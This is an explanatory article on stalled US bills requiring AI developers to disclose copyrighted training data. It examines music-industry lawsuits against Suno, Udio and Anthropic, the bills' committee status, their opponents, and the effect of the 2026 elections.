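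The work needed to answer each request depends on how the developer organizes its data. For music, a developer could fingerprint its audio files once and then check each new request against that index with little effort. A developer with poorly labeled text from dozens of vendors would have a much harder time. Judges could narrow the worst requests under the ordinary rules, but the developer would have to pay lawyers to seek that relief.

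### Would the subpoena have helped Universal?

Universal's own lawsuits give a rough test, because it brought them without a subpoena of this kind and later learned more through discovery.

The suit against Suno offers the strongest argument for the bill. Universal and the other labels named 560 recordings in June 2024. They later explained that these were only examples because Suno would not disclose its training data. After discovery gave them access to that data, they tried to add 61,026 works. Judge F. Dennis Saylor refused in August 2026 and suggested a separate case. Universal and Sony labels filed one in September over 60,202 recordings, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026).

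That is more than 100 times as many recordings as in the first complaint. If each counts as a separate work, the minimum damages for infringement rise from $420,000 to about $45 million, and the maximum from $84 million to about $9 billion. A successful subpoena could have produced the list before the labels sued, and they might have needed only one case. Sony likewise filed a second suit against Udio in New York, over thousands more recordings, after the court refused to let it expand the first, as Law360 reported in *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator*.

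But the subpoena would have done less to prove copying, which Suno has largely conceded. In October 2026, Suno again admitted that it had used a program called YT-DLP to download training audio from YouTube, and again pleaded fair use, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026). It then asked Saylor to pause the second case until he decides the fair use question in the first. Motions that could decide the first case are not due until June 22, 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026).

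The labels accuse Suno of bypassing YouTube's technical protection against copying to download recordings, which is a separate violation from copying them. A TRAIN Act subpoena would not necessarily have revealed the downloading, because the Act covers the identity of the works but not where a developer got them. Universal's 2023 request to the Senate covered sources.

Chen expects owners to have a stronger position in licensing talks if they can prove their work was used. That might well be true for smaller owners, but Universal settled with Udio in October 2025 without the TRAIN Act's subpoena. By July 2026, Sony was the only major music company without a Udio deal (Moon, 2026, *Sony files another lawsuit against AI music generator Udio*).

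The American Federation of Musicians, a union that represents some of the musicians on Universal's recordings, endorsed the TRAIN Act. The union has also sued Universal and Warner over AI settlement money, as Tech Times reported in *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026). Session players usually own no rights in the recordings they play on and so could not request a subpoena under the Act.

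The subpoena would have added even less in the 2023 suit against Anthropic, where the dispute is over fair use and neither side needs more training records to settle it. The publishers asked in March 2026 for a ruling that Anthropic had infringed the lyrics to 499 songs, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged training Claude on the lyrics and argued fair use, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). At the October 21 hearing, Judge Eumi Lee seemed open to that defense and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics from Claude might be fair use, as Law360 reported in *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*.

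In their second suit against Anthropic, a $3 billion case, the publishers accuse the company of mass infringement of sheet music and songbooks, according to Law360's *Music Publishers Fight To Keep $3B Anthropic IP Case Alive*. They had learned of the alleged downloads from the book authors' lawsuit. A judge dismissed their claims, which cover more than 20,000 songs, in November 2026 but let them amend the complaint, Law360 reported in *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*. A TRAIN Act subpoena might not have covered some of these works, because it applies only to works that a developer used in training. Anthropic would not have had to disclose a songbook if it had downloaded it but never trained on it.

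## Who opposes the bills, and why has none become law?

Members of Congress have introduced five disclosure bills since 2024, counting each version of the TRAIN Act separately. All five went to the House or Senate Judiciary Committee, and neither committee has taken any of them up.

| Bill | Introduced | Sponsors | Last recorded status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 disclosure bill (H.R. 7913) | April 2024 | Schiff | Died in committee, January 2025 |
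| TRAIN Act, Senate (S. 5379) | November 2024 | Welch | Died in committee, January 2025 |
| TRAIN Act, Senate (S. 2455) | July 2025 | Welch, Marsha Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Schiff | In committee |
| TRAIN Act, House (H.R. 7209) | January 2026 | Dean, Moran, later Laurel Lee | In committee |
| CLEAR Act (S. 3813) | February 2026 | Schiff, Curtis | In committee |

The current Senate TRAIN Act went to the Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced, and its official file on GovInfo (2025), the government's publishing site, showed no further action when last updated in January 2026. The House version gained a cosponsor in March 2026, Florida Republican Laurel Lee, according to the Congressional Record (2026). In late August it was still in committee with no vote scheduled, according to Modern Action's *TRAIN Act*, a page on a bill-tracking site. Another tracker, PRIA's *CLEAR Act*, still listed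 Schiff's bill only as introduced. Giella mentioned no hearing or vote on the TRAIN Act when she surveyed AI copyright bills in late November.

The current (119th) Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then dies. Its sponsors can reintroduce the same text, but the bill gets a new number, has to gather cosponsors again and goes back to committee. The two bills from 2024 died when the previous Congress ended. Schiff's bill had almost nine months to pass, but the first TRAIN Act had only about six weeks, so its failure is little evidence of how much support it had.

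### A hearing and a lobbying visit

The most prominent Senate hearing on AI training in this period, titled "Too Big to Prosecute?", took place on July 16, 2025, eight days before Welch reintroduced the TRAIN Act. Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chaired it. McDermott (2025) reported in *Hawley Says Congress Must Step in to Fix AI Companies’ Mass Theft* that senators discussed whether AI companies that copied pirated books had a fair use defense or had committed a crime. Maxwell Pritt, a lawyer, told them that Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and others were running "the largest domestic piracy of intellectual property in our nation's history." The novelist David Baldacci said that seeing an AI system produce storylines like his made him feel that someone had stolen everything he had ever created.

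*Copyright in Congress*, a review of 2025 by the Copyright Alliance, which lobbies for copyright owners, reports that senators from both parties agreed that creators needed protection. Hawley then cosponsored the TRAIN Act. The hearing gave the bill's supporters a useful example, though it was not specifically about disclosure. Much of what senators knew about the pirated books came from internal records that authors had obtained through discovery in their lawsuits.

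In April 2026 the Recording Academy, which runs the Grammy Awards, brought musicians to Washington for three days to lobby for the TRAIN Act, the CLEAR Act and the NO FAKES Act, according to *Grammys on the Hill 2026* (Wieduwilt, 2026). The NO FAKES Act would protect people from unauthorized AI copies of their voice or likeness, similar to what Universal had asked for in 2023. On April 22, Welch and Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, met more than 20 artists to discuss the TRAIN and NO FAKES Acts. The press release, *Welch and Blackburn Host 20+ Music Artists on Capitol Hill* (2026), again named Universal as an endorser of the TRAIN Act.

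Two months later, on June 18, the Senate Judiciary Committee voted to advance one of the three bills, the NO FAKES Act, according to Ripon Advance's *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn’s bipartisan NO FAKES Act* (2026). By then the committee had held the TRAIN Act for almost 11 months.

### Who is against disclosure?

It is hard to find a technology trade group that has publicly opposed any of the federal bills by name. Chen wrote that the TRAIN Act had sparked debate in the tech industry, but the most detailed objections to listing works came from BSA and EFF and were about California's A.B. 412. Those objections apply at least as strongly to the CLEAR Act. Companies may also be opposing the federal bills in private, which their lobbying reports would not show. Opponents have little reason to attack a bill publicly while it sits in committee.

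EFF has been more vocal about fair use. On October 30, 2026, it filed a brief in the New York cases against OpenAI. McSherry and Noble (2026) explained the brief in *Rewriting Copyright Law for Generative AI Would Hurt Everyone*. They think the outcome will affect billions of people who are not represented in the case, including researchers, journalists, artists and people with disabilities, so they reject the description of it as authors fighting Big Tech for a share of its profits. Fair use is a general doctrine, so a ruling that narrowed it for OpenAI could also narrow it for a scholar who copies thousands of articles to study them.

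That is a serious argument against restricting training, but someone could accept all of it and still want OpenAI to reveal what it copied. EFF argues against disclosure laws mainly because they would be difficult and costly to comply with.

The Trump administration has also sided with developers on fair use. In July 2025, around the time the administration published its AI Action Plan, Trump questioned whether requiring AI companies to license their training material was practical, as the Recording Academy noted. In March 2026, the White House said in a framework of recommendations for AI legislation that the administration believes training on copyrighted material is legal. It acknowledged that others disagree, supported letting the courts decide, and said Congress should do nothing that "would impact the judiciary's resolution" of the fair use question.

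In September 2026, the Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI. According to Giella, the department argued that the United States has a strong interest in "rejecting any argument" that training language models on copyrighted text violates copyright law. Six months earlier, the administration had asked Congress to leave that question to judges. The brief is compatible with that request because it doesn't bind the court, but the administration is clearly not neutral.

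Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that the administration had no specific position on whether copyright owners should share in the value their works create for AI companies. He said it did believe developers should be allowed to train on publicly available material, according to Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from July 2026* (2026).

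### Does disclosure conflict with the White House position?

On the ordinary reading of the framework, it doesn't, because neither the TRAIN Act nor the CLEAR Act changes the fair use test.

Disclosure might even help the courts do what the White House wants. Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, told senators in May 2026 that training is likely to be fair use in some circumstances and not in others. The relevant facts, according to *Testimony of Shira Perlmutter* (2026), include which works a developer used, for what purpose, and where it got them. A judge needs training records to establish those facts. The White House also suggested that Congress consider letting copyright owners negotiate with AI companies as a group without breaking antitrust law. Negotiating would be easier if owners knew which companies had used their work.

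An opponent could answer that the framework warns Congress against *any* action that would affect the courts' decision, and that disclosure would affect it in practice. Subpoenas would probably lead to more lawsuits, and the TRAIN Act's presumption of copying would help the plaintiffs in some of them. But this argument relies heavily on the word "any", and the presumption doesn't settle whether the copying was fair use.

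The CLEAR Act's court order is harder to reconcile with the administration's view that developers should be free to train on public material, because it could force a developer to withdraw a lawfully trained model for failing to file a notice. The administration would probably object to the order, but Congress could drop it and rely on a larger fine while still requiring disclosure.

### Why have the bills stalled?

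Committee chairs don't have to explain why a bill hasn't had a vote, so any account of the delay is partly guesswork. Only a few percent of bills become law in any Congress, and copyright law tends to change slowly. Perlmutter's testimony includes two examples. The Copyright Office recommended a tribunal for small copyright claims in 2013, and Congress created it in 2020. The office published its report on music licensing in 2015, and Congress passed the resulting law in 2018. By comparison, the two-year-old TRAIN Act is not unusually late.

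The first TRAIN Act failed for lack of time, but that doesn't explain why the second has not become law, since it will have had more than 17 months by the end of this Congress. The second bill also has support on the Senate Judiciary Committee, where all four of its Senate sponsors sit.

#### Other copyright bills

Congress did take up copyright issues. A House subcommittee hearing on June 30, 2026 focused on online piracy and AI replicas, according to Legis1's *House Committee Weighs Copyright, AI and Anti-Piracy Web Reforms* (2026). Kim's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from September 2026* (2026) describes a "great flurry" of copyright activity that month before members left to campaign. Law360's *Bipartisan Legislation Floated To Fight Foreign-Website Piracy* reported that members of both chambers have introduced bills to let courts block foreign pirate sites.

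The TRAIN and CLEAR Acts were competing with other copyright bills for attention. Perlmutter counted about two dozen bills in this Congress that would affect the copyright statute. The priorities she called "ripe for legislative action" included protection against AI replicas, payment for recordings played on the radio, and the blocking of pirate sites. Record companies want those laws too, so the music industry's requests compete for the same committees' time. Senators from both parties had already voiced strong support for radio payments at a hearing in December 2025. This competition may have held back the disclosure bills, but that is only an inference.

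#### Other AI bills

Some of the competing proposals come from the TRAIN Act's own sponsors. Hawley has the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, and Blackburn has drafted the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. Giella explained that both would go much further than disclosure by making developers liable for training on some or all copyrighted material.

When Blackburn outlined her proposal in December 2025, it also included a duty to publish a "Training Data Use Record," according to the Copyright Alliance. If that duty became law, Schiff's public notices might be largely redundant. But the proposal probably won't pass in that form, because it would let people sue over training that the White House considers legal.

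Other members have proposed general AI laws. A bipartisan Senate bill from September 2026 would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*. A draft House bill from June would make large developers disclose "catastrophic" risks. It would also bar states for three years from enforcing laws aimed at AI model development, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That ban could cover California's AB 2013, the training data law now in force, which could leave songwriters with less information about training data than they have now.

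#### The courts

The White House has asked Congress in writing to leave fair use to the courts, which is direct evidence that politicians are using the pending cases as a reason to wait. There is less evidence that individual members of Congress held back the disclosure bills for this reason.

Congress would have a fairly sensible reason to wait for the courts. If they decide that training is fair use, a songwriter who discovers her songs in a training dataset may be unable to do much about it. But if they decide it isn't, she will badly want to know whether her songs were used, and she could lose her claim while Congress waits. Copyright owners have three years to sue. Many courts start counting only when the owner discovers the infringement or should have discovered it, but a developer could argue that she should have suspected it long ago.

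#### Industry opposition

Technology companies have left the thinnest public record, but the NO FAKES Act suggests something about their influence. It shares some supporters with the TRAIN Act and went through the same committee. But YouTube and OpenAI endorsed the 2025 version of NO FAKES, and the White House framework also favored protecting people's voices and likenesses. The TRAIN Act has no comparable support from a large AI developer. AI bills for artists may advance when the big technology companies find them acceptable. One comparison can't prove this, especially as NO FAKES was already further along and addresses a harm that is easier to explain to voters.

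### What the November elections change

Democrats won control of the House and Senate in November 2026 and take over in January. Digital Content Next, a trade body for online publishers, then said this opened "new opportunities" on copyright, in a headline carried by Newsroom America. Party control may matter less on this issue than on others, since the TRAIN Act and the CLEAR Act both have Republican sponsors.

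The committees will have new leaders in 2027. Schiff was the senior Democrat on the Senate's intellectual property subcommittee in 2026, so he is well placed to chair it and could then hold a hearing on his own CLEAR Act. Tillis, the Republican who chaired the subcommittee in 2026 and had questioned Universal's general counsel in 2023, did not run for another term. The chair of the full Judiciary Committee would still decide which bills get a vote.

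Most of the Senate sponsors were not up for election this year. Welch's term runs until January 2029, and the terms of Schiff, Hawley, Curtis and Blackburn run until January 2031. But Blackburn entered the race for governor of Tennessee, and she would have to give up her Senate seat to take that office. Every House seat was up for election, and a member will have to reintroduce the TRAIN Act there.

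Passing a transparency bill will still be difficult. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster, and Congress needs a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override a presidential veto. Trump remains president until January 2029, so his administration's views on AI training will matter as much in the next Congress as they did in this one. By September 2026, lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI but would not necessarily do so quickly, according to *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026).

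Lawmakers may also start with payment instead of disclosure. Giella's list of options for 2027 includes voluntary licenses, collective licensing bodies like those in the music industry, a right for creators to opt out, and compulsory licenses, under which developers could use a work without the owner's consent if they paid a set fee. Any scheme that paid owners according to how much of their work a developer used would need records of that use. Congress might therefore have to write a disclosure rule even if the TRAIN and CLEAR Acts never get a vote.
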